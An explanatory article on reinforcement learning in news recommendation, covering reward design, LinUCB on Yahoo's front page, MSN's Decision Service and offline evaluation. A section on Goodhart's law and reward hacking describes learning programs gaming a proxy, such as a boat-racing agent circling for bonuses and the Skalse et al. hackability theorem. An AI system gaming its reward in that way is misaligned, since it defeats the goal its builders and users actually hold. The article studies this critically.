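# Reinforcement learning in news recommendation: choosing a reward when engagement is the clearest signal

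## Reinforcement learning, rewards and what a news site can measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that raise a number, called the reward. News sites have used it to decide which stories to show each reader. The system's builders have to choose the reward, and the easiest things for a news site to measure are what readers click, how long they stay and whether they come back. Editors care about those things, but they also care whether a story is accurate, whether it matters and whether the page as a whole covers the day's news, none of which can be counted directly.

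### The learning loop on a front page

A reinforcement learning program might choose the story for the top slot of a news site's front page. When a reader opens the site, the program receives a description of the situation, called the state, which might include the hour, the reader's device, the topics she read last week and the stories available. The program then takes an action by putting one story in the slot. The site turns the reader's response into a reward, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The process repeats with a new state, which might describe the same reader scrolling on or returning tomorrow, or a different reader. The rule that connects states to actions is called the policy, and it can involve chance. For example, a policy might show a budget story to 70% of readers like this one and a football story to the other 30%.

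Working systems add more steps to this. *Personalized News Recommendation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes a typical workflow. The platform selects a small set of candidates from a large pool, ranks them with a model of the reader's inferred interests, displays the top few, and uses the reader's response to update her profile.

Learning happens through small corrections. In one simple version the program stores an estimate $Q$ of the reward for each pairing of state and story, and after each showing it moves the estimate a little way towards what happened:

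$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(R - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is a small step size. If the estimate is 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, a click raises the estimate to 0.109 and a non-click lowers it to 0.099. Over thousands of showings, the estimate settles near the story's real click rate, and the policy shifts towards stories with high estimates.

The outcome enters that formula only through $R$. If two newsrooms with the same readers and stories both set the reward to clicks, their programs make the same corrections and arrive at the same front page, even if one newsroom wants to inform voters and the other wants to amuse commuters. This is why *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, leaves the definition of the reward to the user of the method. Li (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, illustrates the problem with King Midas,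 who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold but did not mean his food and family.

The formula also needs a value of $R$ for every decision the program learns from. The value can be zero, and in many tasks it usually is. But if no editor has yet judged a story's importance, the score is missing rather than zero, and the program can only skip the story or fill in a guess.

*Improving News Recommendations through Hybrid Sentiment Modelling and Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) illustrates how much a recommender's results depend on the reward its builders supply. The program learned from a placeholder reward and came to favour positive news whatever the sentiment of the current state. Its estimates of long-term reward were about 12.5 in the positive state and 8.6 to 8.75 in the other two. In one of the paper's five sample decisions, however, the program recommended negative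 news for a strongly negative article. The paper's discussion offers a general liking for uplifting stories as one possible cause of the preference for positive news, but a placeholder reward is poor evidence of what readers like.

### Rewards now and rewards later

A choice of story can affect more than the next click, so many methods add up rewards over time. The usual sum is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

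where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward for the present decision and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ a click on the present decision counts in full, a click on the next one counts 0.9, and a click ten decisions later counts about 0.35. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the decisions never stop: a steady reward of 1 adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

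The choice of $\gamma$ can change which story the program shows. Suppose a lurid story gets 0.06 more clicks per showing than another story, but puts readers off slightly, so that every later decision yields 0.01 fewer clicks. The discounted future loss is $0.01 \times \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the loss is 0.01, and the program shows the lurid story. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 0.09, which outweighs the gain, and the program shows the other story. The switch happens at $\gamma = 6/7$, or about 0.86.

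A bandit learns which option gives the highest immediate reward and ignores any effect on later situations. A contextual bandit also uses information about the reader and the story. Wu and colleagues credit LinUCB, an algorithm its designers tested on Yahoo's front page, as the first to treat personalised news recommendation as a contextual bandit problem. A later system, DRN, included future rewards and counted return visits as well as clicks. Li advises builders to check whether a contextual bandit or supervised learning (learning from examples with known right answers) would suit a problem better before they try full reinforcement learning, which plans ahead and needs a great deal of data.

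A high $\gamma$ gives future rewards more weight, but it doesn't change what counts as a reward. A program with clicks as its reward and $\gamma = 0.99$ will sometimes give up a click today for several next week, but it will never give one up just to help a reader understand the budget.

Both kinds of method are also limited because a reader's click on the storm warning doesn't show whether she would have clicked the budget story in its place. The program has to find out through exploration, which means sometimes showing stories whose appeal is still uncertain. On a news site it has to do this quickly because, as Wu and colleagues point out, new stories arrive all day and old ones soon expire. Signals that take a month to arrive are therefore of little use for most stories.

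### What a news site can record

Readers seldom rate news stories. Wu and colleagues found that most systems therefore learn from behaviour, mainly from clicks. The main signals differ in how soon they arrive, how many there are, and what besides the story influences them.

| Signal | Arrives within | Volume | Sources of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Seconds | A yes or no for every impression | Headline, picture, position on the page, slips of the thumb |
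| Reading time | Minutes | One figure for every story opened | Length of the story, reading speed, a tab left open |
| Scroll depth | Minutes | One figure for every story opened | Skimming, page layout, length of the story |
| Return visit | Hours to weeks | One outcome per reader per period | Habit, the day's events, every other story the reader saw |
| Subscription | Days to months | Very few | Price, special offers, months of earlier reading |

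A site needs far more impressions to compare stories by subscriptions than by clicks, because subscriptions are much rarer. If two stories have click rates of 6% and 12%, about 180 impressions of each are enough to put the gap at two standard errors, a rough threshold for telling a difference from chance. If they instead bring in one and two subscriptions per 10,000 impressions, the same two-to-one ratio, the site needs about 120,000 impressions of each. A large portal may manage that before the stories go stale, but a regional paper probably won't, and certainly not for every story it publishes.

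Slow signals such as subscriptions are also hard to attribute to particular stories. A reader who subscribes in March may have opened forty stories since January. If the developers divide the credit evenly, an investigation that persuaded her to subscribe counts the same as a horoscope she opened. Crediting only the last story before the payment page mostly measures where that page appears.

Clicks avoid both difficulties, but a reader clicks before reading the story, so a click reflects the appeal of the headline and picture. Wu and colleagues describe click data as very noisy and an unreliable sign of interest. Reading time partly corrects for this. They describe one model that predicts both clicks and satisfaction, and infers satisfaction from each reader's own reading speed, since a minute on a page means something different for a fast reader than for a slow one. A few evaluations also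 use reading time and explicit dislikes. These signals better measure what a reader gets out of a story, but they still measure only that one reader's response.

### Why editorial quality is hard to score

Editorial quality here means what editors judge in a story or a selection: accuracy, importance, originality, range and taste. Editors can supply few of these judgements. A site may log a million impressions in a morning, while an editor who scored a story every two minutes for eight hours would score 240. Careful judgements are also slow, and an inaccuracy may come to light only when somebody complains a week later. Competent editors disagree too, most obviously about taste but also about importance. A school closure can lead the local paper without appearing in the national one.

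The range of topics poses a different problem because it is a property of the whole page rather than of any single story. A fourth good article about the election may add less to the page than an adequate one about hospitals. A program that scores each story separately and adds up the scores will not account for this unless someone adds a term for it.

News can also benefit people who did not read it. An investigation into a care home may draw few readers but still lead an inspector to act, which helps the residents. Someone who reads a storm warning may phone a neighbour. Coverage of a council can keep councillors careful even in weeks when hardly anyone reads it. A news site cannot measure these benefits by recording what readers do on its pages, however detailed the records are.

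Editors may be unable to put a number on everything they value. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, on which maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward can capture all that people mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions under which this holds, without confirming or refuting it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw attention to one of these conditions, completeness, which requires the person with the goal to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. Some philosophers doubt that people's values meet this condition. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and the same may be true of a carefully checked court report and a brilliant piece of criticism.

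This objection seems to deserve only partial weight for a front page. There is one top slot, so every day an editor compares the court report with the criticism and picks one. But a reward function needs a steady rate of exchange between accuracy and taste, and picking a lead on a given evening is far from having one.

### Three stories and one slot

In an invented example, a site has one slot and three stories: a vote on the national budget, the separation of a celebrity couple, and a storm warning. The site has estimated how likely readers are to click each story, and its editors have scored each story's value from 0 to 10.

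| Story | Click probability | Editors' value | Click probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget vote | 0.04 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Celebrity separation | 0.12 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Storm warning | 0.06 | 10 | 0.60 |

If the reward is clicks, the program shows the separation story, which gets twice as many clicks as the storm warning and three times as many as the budget vote. If the reward is instead click probability times value, the program shows the storm warning and ranks the separation story last.

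The product may be a sensible compromise, but it rests on assumptions. It counts a story's value only when somebody clicks, which leaves out the care-home residents and the careful councillors. The budget vote's click rate is so low that the story would need a score of 15, on a ten-point scale, to rank above the storm. The result also depends on the editors' scores. If a colleague gave the separation a 6, reasoning that people enjoy it and enjoyment counts, its product would be 0.72 and it would take the slot.

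The zero point of the scale also matters. Adding ten to every score keeps the gaps between the stories the same, but the products become 0.76 for the budget, 1.44 for the separation and 1.20 for the storm, so the separation ranks first again. Multiplying makes sense only if a score of zero means that a click on the story is worth nothing, and editors who score stories from 0 to 10 may never have considered whether their zero means that.

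### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Clicks in this example are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Proxies often work tolerably until somebody optimises them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes Goodhart's law as the observation that optimising a proxy tends to produce perverse results. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In one of the paper's examples, universities whose standing depended partly on appearing selective rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

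Reward hacking is the same problem in a learning system. The program raises the proxy in a way that lowers, or fails to serve, the goal it stands for. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect bonus items instead of racing. Skalse and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed as the proxy kept climbing. For a newsroom, this means that an early trial in which clicks and quality both rise does not show that they will keep rising together.

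### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues ask what it would take for a proxy to be safe however the program improves it. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of the true reward under a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total of the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

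$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two rewards are hackable if the proxy ranks some policy $\pi$ above another policy $\pi'$ and the true reward ranks them the other way round. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Clicks and click-times-value are hackable in the example above because they rank "always show the separation" and "always show the storm" in opposite orders.

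A pair of rewards is unhackable if either reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same total. A pair is also unhackable if the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, so the proxy is as good as the true reward. By the main theorem, these are the only unhackable pairs when the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every small adjustment of that policy's probabilities. The theorem applies when there are finitely many states and actions and the reward depends only on the current state and action, regardless of how one state leads to the next.

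The three stories show why the condition is restrictive. Suppose click-times-value is the true reward, and the site finds a proxy that puts the stories in the right order, with 3 for the storm, 2 for the budget and 1 for the separation. If the program must always show the same story, the proxy ranks every option correctly. If the program can choose stories at random, the ranking can be wrong. Showing the storm 40% of the time and the separation 60% has a true value of $0.4 \times 0.60 + 0.6 \times 0.24 = 0.384$, which is higher than the 0.36 from always showing the budget. Under the proxy, the mixture scores $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.8$ and the budget scores 2, so the order is reversed. To avoid every such reversal, the proxy would have to place the budget exactly a third of the way up from the separation to the storm, as the true values do, which would make it the true reward on a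 different scale.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem in another way, which is perhaps easier to picture. The proof starts from any policy and considers small changes to its probabilities. If some change raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, a small step in that direction gives a hackable pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the two rewards must rank the policies in the same order.

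Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds when one considers only policies that come within some fixed margin of the highest possible proxy reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. The problem is therefore not limited to odd policies that no competent program would settle on. The theorem also covers a program that mostly shows its best guess and occasionally explores.

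Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the program may only choose from a fixed, finite list of policies, with no mixing. Skalse and colleagues show that in this case every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. For the three stories, one such proxy is 1 for the storm and 0 for the others. It gives the budget and the separation the same reward, but it never reverses the true order. The 2026 paper corrects a small error in the original statement by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted) must not all lie on one line. With only two stories they always do, and a non-trivial proxy then either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

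The theorem proves that a damaging trade exists somewhere among the possible policies, but not how likely a particular program is to find it or how much quality would be lost. In the mixture example the gap was 0.024, which no newsroom would notice. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with excellent journalism and few clicks, which a program pursuing clicks would probably never try. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and they write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The experimental evidence they cite is mixed. One study built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

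The theorem also assumes that a true reward exists, with a number for every action in every state. If editors' values don't fit on one scale, there is no such reward to compare clicks with. That doesn't make clicks any safer as a reward, but it does mean that no one can use the theorem to judge a real front page.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, that is closer to what an editor would ask. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and call it hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did. On a news site, the obvious reference is the page the editors were already making. Finding out whether the program's page is worse than theirs requires editorial judgements of both pages, which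 a click log doesn't contain.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that builders have to prevent reward hacking by limiting the available policies or how hard the program optimises, unless they give up optimising a reward. A newsroom can limit the policies by having editors choose the story pool. The theorem still applies to any pool of at least two stories, but the program can't fill any one slot with a story worse than the weakest one the editors let in.

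## Yahoo's front page: clicks as the reward, editors choosing the stories

Editors at Yahoo, the web portal, picked a small pool of stories for the front page, and a program was limited to choosing among them to get as many clicks as possible. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), Li, Chu and colleagues treated that choice as a contextual bandit problem and proposed LinUCB to solve it. Their results are all click rates, so what happened to editorial quality can only be inferred from their description of the pool and from what other Yahoo researchers and editors said about it.

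### The Today module

The Today module was the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. It displayed four stories, mostly news, and featured one with a large picture, a headline and a short summary. Editors maintained the pool of candidate stories and refreshed it every hour. They had once picked the four stories as well, so every visitor at a given moment saw the same ones. *Online Models for Content Optimization* (Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, 2008) describes the system that took over picking the four stories.

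Li and colleagues worked only on the featured position. Each visit is one decision, and the possible actions are the stories in the pool. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks the featured story and 0 otherwise, so a story's average reward is its click-through rate (CTR).

The program had data on each reader's gender, age band (one of ten), location (one of about 200), and about 1,000 yes-or-no categories that summarised what the reader had looked at on Yahoo's sites. It had less data on the stories, only topic tags that editors had added and categories inferred from the web address. None of this data indicated whether a story was important or accurate.

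These lists were too long to store and retrieve quickly for every visit. Li and colleagues therefore used click records from September 2008 to sort readers into five groups with similar tastes. They then described each reader with six numbers. The first five showed how closely the reader matched each group and added up to 1, and the sixth was always 1.

### How LinUCB chooses

For every story $a$ in the pool, LinUCB keeps a list of coefficients $\hat\theta_a$, one for each of the reader's numbers $x$. It estimates her click probability by multiplying each number by its coefficient and adding the results, written $x^\top\hat\theta_a$. If there were only two groups, a story might have coefficients of 0.06 and 0.02. A reader who matched the first group by 0.7 and the second by 0.3 would have an estimated click probability of $0.7 \times 0.06 + 0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.048$.

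The coefficients come from ridge regression, a form of line-fitting that holds them near zero until there is enough data to move them. The program stores a matrix $A_a$ for each story, which records what kinds of reader have seen it, and a vector $b_a$, which records what kinds of reader have clicked. When a story enters the pool, $A_a$ is the identity matrix and $b_a$ is all zeros. Each visit then takes four steps:

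1. For every story, compute the coefficients $\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$ and the estimate $x^\top\hat\theta_a$.
2. Add a bonus for uncertainty, $\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$, which is large when few readers like this one have seen the story.
3. Show the story with the highest sum.
4. Observe the reward $r$ and update the records of that story only, adding $xx^\top$ to $A_a$ and $r\,x$ to $b_a$.

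The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Li and colleagues give the formula $\alpha = 1 + \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$, which under their assumptions keeps the true click probability within one bonus of the estimate with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is about 2.36. They note that such values may be larger than necessary, and they chose $\alpha$ for their experiments by trying several values on one day's data.

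A second version of LinUCB adds 36 coefficients that all stories share, one for each pairing of a number describing the reader with a number describing the story. Clicks on one sports story can then inform the estimate for the next one before anybody has seen it, whereas the first version has no data on a story until readers have seen it.

### An uncertain story goes first

Suppose the pool holds a football transfer story that has run all morning and a newer report on hospital waiting times. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the reader belongs entirely to one group, and leave out the constant. The estimate is then clicks divided by one more than the number of showings to that group, and the bonus is $\alpha$ divided by the square root of the same number. With $\alpha = 0.5$:

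| Story | Showings to the group | Clicks | Estimate | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football transfer | 9,999 | 600 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| Hospital waiting times | 399 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

The program shows the hospital report, even though its estimated click rate is lower. If the reader clicks, the estimate rises to 0.0524, and if she doesn't, it falls to 0.0499. The bonus shrinks very slightly either way.

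If readers keep clicking the hospital report 5% of the time, its sum drops below 0.065 after about 700 more showings. The program then goes back to showing the football story, apart from an occasional retest. If the real rate is 7%, the estimate rises as the bonus shrinks, and the program keeps showing the hospital report. A new story has an estimate of zero but a bonus of 0.5, far above any plausible click rate, so the program tries it at once.

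The program gives a serious story a trial before dropping it, which an editor might like, but the trial only measures how often people click. A report that every voter ought to see, with a well-established click rate of 3%, gets almost no bonus and stays at the bottom.

### Replaying randomly served traffic

Testing a new bandit on live readers takes a lot of resources, and a bad one annoys them. Testing on old records takes fewer, but the records don't show how readers would have responded to stories they weren't shown, including any the new algorithm would have picked.

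Yahoo avoided this problem by setting aside a random sample of visits and showing a randomly chosen story from the pool on each one. Li and colleagues replay those visits in order. For each visit, they give the algorithm the reader's features and the list of available stories, and it picks a story. If its pick matches the story the reader saw, they count the click or non-click and the algorithm learns from it. If not, they discard the visit and leave the algorithm's records unchanged.

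Replay is fair because the logged stories were served at random. Suppose 10% of sports fans and 2% of other readers click the football story, and fans make up half the audience. An algorithm that shows the story to everybody would have a CTR of 6%. If editors had shown the story only to fans, every matching visit in the log would come from a fan, and the replay estimate would be 10%. With random serving, fans and other readers are equally likely to have seen the story, so the matching visits contain both in the right proportion and the replay estimate is about 6%.

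More generally, with $K$ stories in the pool, any choice the algorithm makes has a $1/K$ chance of matching the log, whoever the reader is and whether or not she would click. The matching visits are therefore a fair sample of all visits. Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of visits and clicks is exactly as likely in replay as it would be live, so the average reward in replay is an unbiased estimate of the live average. Replay needs a lot of data, because collecting $T$ matching visits takes $KT$ logged ones on average. With about 20 stories in the pool, 40 million logged visits yield roughly 2 million matches.

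Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) checked replay against live traffic in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. Over ten days in November 2009, replay's CTR estimate for Yahoo's serving policy was very close to the live CTR each day. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier compared algorithms using records of what editors chose to show, and found that the differences between algorithms did not correlate well with live results.

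The proof behind replay assumes that visits are independent of one another, so replay cannot detect when a selection gets clicks today but makes readers less likely to come back next month. Replay also measures the program without anyone intervening, whereas live serving had rules that the logs didn't record, such as forcing a story onto the page during a given period. Li and colleagues found that these rules changed the CTRs of different algorithms by roughly the same factor, so the algorithms could still be compared.

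### Where the extra clicks came from

Li and colleagues tuned the algorithms on about 4.7 million events from 1 May 2009 and tested them on the week of 3 to 9 May. The dataset has over 33 million events according to the abstract, but the test week has about 36 million according to the experimental section. They imagined the site using a small share of visits for learning and showing the story with the highest current estimate on the rest. The table lists CTRs for the larger share, divided by the CTR of random serving to keep Yahoo's real figures secret.

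The baseline, ε-greedy, shows a random story in a small fraction of visits and otherwise shows the story with the highest estimated click-through rate. Like LinUCB, UCB adds an uncertainty bonus to each story's estimate, but it doesn't use information about the reader.

| Algorithm | Uses reader features | CTR, all data | CTR, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | No | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB | No | 1.594 | 1.354 |
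| ε-greedy with separate coefficients per story | Yes | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB with separate coefficients per story | Yes | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB with some shared coefficients | Yes | 1.730 | 1.482 |

The headline 12.5% lift in clicks is a rise in relative CTR from 1.596 to 1.795. Most of it comes from using information about the reader. Adding the reader features to ε-greedy raises its CTR by 10.8%, while adding only the exploration bonus doesn't raise it.

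This reverses when data is scarce. Li and colleagues let the algorithms learn from a random 1% of the events but used all of them to measure the results. The features alone add 2.3% and the bonus alone adds 9.7%. LinUCB with shared coefficients does best, 20.1% above the baseline, because it can apply what it learns about one story to others. With plentiful data, the sharing slightly hurts performance, and the lift is only 8.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

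Li and colleagues withheld data from the algorithms to imitate a much larger pool of stories with the same number of readers. They point out that editors had picked the existing pool by hand, and that a site that wanted more choice, or wanted software to select the pool, might have too many stories for even Yahoo's traffic to test. They treat this as a problem of learning speed, but if software selected the pool, editors would also lose the only point at which a person had judged the stories.

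### How much the editors' pool protected

The case for a click reward here is that editors chose the stories, so the program could put them in a poor order but couldn't let a poor story in. Agarwal and colleagues come close to making this argument. They write that they concentrate on click-through rate because web content has no reliable measure of quality or trust, and the mix of stories in the pool already reflects the site's "voice" and topicality. They also describe every story in the pool as high quality, which made it hard to gain clicks just by removing bad ones. Li and colleagues also call the displayed stories high-quality and say editors curated the pool, but they don't report any measurement of quality.

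Editors did decide which stories entered the pool. *How Yahoo Got To A Billion Clicks* (Boyd, 2011), a *Fast Company* article, reported that the program, by then named CORE, could not search the thousands of stories from Yahoo's own writers and partners and could choose only from those the front-page editors gave it. If the editors would score every story in the pool at 6 or more out of 10, the program's choice in any one showing can be at most 4 points worse than the best available story, rather than as many as 10 with no filter.

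The order of stories matters because on a page with one featured position, a low rank can mean that hardly anyone sees the story. Boyd visited on the day of a speech by President Obama on withdrawing troops from Afghanistan. CORE predicted that the story would do very badly, and the early clicks were consistent with that prediction. The editors overrode the program so that every visitor would see the story at least once, and accepted the loss of clicks. Clicks and editorial value ranked two stories in opposite orders here, even though the editors had approved both.

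Overrides were another safeguard, in addition to the pool. Agarwal and colleagues describe overrides that put breaking news straight into the top position, and a Yahoo press release that appears in Battelle Media's *Yahoo Visualizes Its Content Core* (2012) promised that editors could override the program at any time. Li and colleagues describe editors picking, refreshing and tagging the stories, but don't mention this power.

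The claim that the pool's mix takes care of "voice" is the weakest step. Agarwal and colleagues define voice as the nature and mix of the content, but the pool's mix may not carry over to the stories selected from it. If a pool of 16 has eight serious stories and eight light ones, and the light ones get more clicks, the four on display can all be light. In *Recommender Systems*, a lecture on the Yahoo work, Agarwal (2011) states the goal as maximising clicks subject to constraints on voice, freshness and diversity, which seems a better description of what a front page needs.

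Clicks also influenced what went into the pool. The editors watched a dashboard of CORE's results all day and, by Boyd's account, learned from it what to offer next. Months before the British royal wedding of 2011, they noticed rising interest in the bride's sister and had stories about her ready for the day. After the shooting of Congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, they tested stories with several angles, and the one that did best was about the aide who tried to save her. Some of what they learned was useful for more than attracting clicks, for instance that teenagers click on science stories. Liz Lufkin, who ran the front page, said they wanted to make the Afghanistan story more relevant, not sensationalise it. Still, if editors choose the pool partly by clicks, their filter is no longer an independent check on a click reward.

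The gains in clicks also don't show whether readers got a better page. In a month-long live test, Agarwal and colleagues' programs raised CTR by 30% to 60% over the editors' placement, mainly because more people clicked at all. Boyd gives Yahoo's figure of a 270% increase in clicks over two years, which also includes the effect of whatever the editors learned in that time. Either better timing or a shift towards lighter stories would produce such gains. Someone would have had to compare the stories on the two versions of the page to tell which was responsible.

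Yahoo's researchers also considered rewards other than clicks. In his lecture Agarwal calls CTR a proxy for engagement, most widely used "despite imperfections", and shows how to trade clicks for something else. Suppose one story has a CTR of 5% and a value of 5 per click, and another has a CTR of 4.9% and a value of 10. Over 1,000 visits, showing the second loses one click but raises the total value from 250 to 490. This is the click-times-value reward from the three-story example, but here the values are revenue and engagement. *Content Recommendation on Web Portals* (2013), a review of the field, reports that researchers went on to optimise CTR and reading time together for links on Yahoo's homepage. It also lists ensuring quality in a large pool as an open problem. Yahoo's pool was small enough for editors to put together by hand. Agarwal and colleagues had worked with 16 stories at a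 time, and by 2011 Boyd counted between 50 and 100 packages of headlines, pictures and links.

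## MSN: click rewards at full scale, and a portal that later cut its editors

In January 2016 Microsoft began using a contextual bandit to order the stories on the homepage of MSN, its news portal. As at Yahoo, the reward was clicks and editors chose the pool. Four years later Microsoft started dismissing the editors, so the portal's later history bears on how much protection a pool chosen by people had given. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, describe the system. (Alekh Agarwal of Microsoft Research is not the Agarwal who worked on Yahoo's front page.)

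### Explore, log, learn, deploy

The Decision Service is general-purpose software for choices that a site or machine makes over and over. On MSN a choice begins when a reader requests the homepage. If she is logged in, the service receives her age, her location and the topics of stories she has clicked before. Otherwise it receives only her location. Editors have already selected and ranked a list of stories, typically a few dozen, and each story comes with a description of its topic. The service then runs through four steps:

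1. **Explore.** It picks a story for the most prominent slot in a segment of the page. On 33% of requests it picks at random from the editors' list, and on the rest it picks the story it currently expects to get the most clicks. With 20 stories on the list, the favourite has a 68.65% chance of appearing and each of the others has 1.65%.
2. **Log.** It records the reader's details, the story, the probability with which it picked that story, and whether she clicked within ten minutes.
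3. **Learn.** It updates the policy with the new records.
4. **Deploy.** It sends the updated policy to MSN's servers every five minutes.

Editors can lock a slot so that the service doesn't change it. The service learns only from the top slot and uses the same policy to fill the others, because treating a whole page as one action would create too many actions, since 20 stories can fill five slots in 1,860,480 ways. Learning from one slot takes much less data, but the reward doesn't reflect whether the page as a whole covers a range of subjects.

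### Judging a policy that nobody has tried

The logged probability makes old records useful for testing new policies. Yahoo's replay method needed visits on which every story had the same chance of appearing. Inverse propensity scoring, also called inverse propensity weighting, works with unequal chances as well. It divides each reward by the probability $p_t$ of the choice that earned it:

$$\hat\mu(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\,\frac{r_t}{p_t}$$

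Here $N$ is the number of logged decisions, $x_t$ is the reader's details, $a_t$ is the story shown and $r_t$ is the reward. The term $\mathbb{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}$ is 1 if the policy $\pi$ would have picked the story the reader saw, and 0 if not.

Suppose a log covers 2,000 requests, half of them from football fans. The program showed fans a football story with probability 0.9 and a budget story with probability 0.1, and did the reverse for everyone else.

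| Readers | Story | Probability | Showings | Clicks | Clicks ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | Football | 0.9 | 900 | 90 | 100 |
| Fans | Budget | 0.1 | 100 | 3 | 30 |
| Others | Football | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 20 |
| Others | Budget | 0.9 | 900 | 45 | 50 |

The football story's raw click rate is 92 out of 1,000, or 9.2%, which overstates its appeal to readers as a whole because mostly fans saw it. The estimated rate if everyone had seen it is (100 + 20) / 2,000, or 6%. The equivalent estimate for the budget story, from the same log, is 4%. A policy that shows football to fans and the budget to everyone else has an estimated click rate of 7.5%.

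An A/B test would need a separate group of readers for each of those policies. With inverse propensity scoring, each record helps evaluate every policy that would have made the same choice, including policies devised after the data was collected. Agarwal and colleagues mention a scenario in which a site could compare a billion policies using as much data as 21 A/B tests would need.

The estimates are noisy for choices the program rarely made. One more click on the football story from a reader who isn't a fan would count as ten and raise the 6% estimate to 6.5%. If the program never showed football to such readers, the log would contain no evidence of how they would respond, so the service has to keep exploring.

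Editors can unknowingly distort these calculations. Suppose the program gave a storm warning a 2% chance, and an editor then put it at the top for everyone. If the log keeps the 2%, each click on the warning counts fifty times. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated this mistake by overriding 10% of the choices in MSN's training data, the estimate of the learned policy's performance was off by a factor of three. The Decision Service records its own choice when it makes it, before any editor or business rule can change it.

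### Changing the reward, and waiting for it

Agarwal and colleagues describe a good reward as a good proxy for the true long-term objective, such as readers' long-term satisfaction. They expect sites to revise the reward over time. A site can try a new reward by recalculating the rewards in its old log, without running the experiment again, as long as it recorded the observations that the new reward requires.

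This could be useful to a newsroom. In the example above, suppose editors give the football story a value of 2 and the budget story a value of 9, and the newsroom wants to use clicks times value as the reward.

| Policy | Clicks per request | Clicks × value per request |
|---|---|---|
| Football for everyone | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| Budget for everyone | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| Football for fans, budget for others | 0.075 | 0.325 |

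The mixed policy gets the most clicks, but showing everyone the budget story scores highest on the new reward. Before changing anything on the site, the editors would know that the switch would lose about 3.5 clicks per hundred requests. The log records which story each reader saw, so they could also score the stories afterward, but they couldn't find out whether the reader understood the budget because no one recorded that.

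Slow signals are harder to use. The service waits the full ten minutes before it learns from any request, even if the user clicks immediately, because otherwise stories that get quick clicks would distort the learning. In a simulation where clicks on the two most popular stories arrived before the rest, the policy's estimated performance during training was 1.3 times its performance in testing. Ten minutes is long enough to record a click and perhaps some reading time, but not a return visit the next morning.

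The site could wait longer for its rewards, but the news would change in the meantime. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and stopped updating it. It got 73% as many clicks as a freshly trained policy on the second day, and 46% as many on the third. A program that waited two days for its rewards would learn mostly about stories that were already gone. Features that stay relevant for longer, such as topics, might reduce the loss.

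The same time limit is a problem for rare signals. For simple linear policies, the designers' rule of thumb is that the number of rewarded events collected before readers' responses shift should be much larger than the number of stories times the number of features. With 20 stories and 100 features, that means well over 2,000 events. A portal with 1,000 requests a second and a 5% click rate would collect 2,000 clicks in 40 seconds, but very few news sites sell 2,000 subscriptions in a day.

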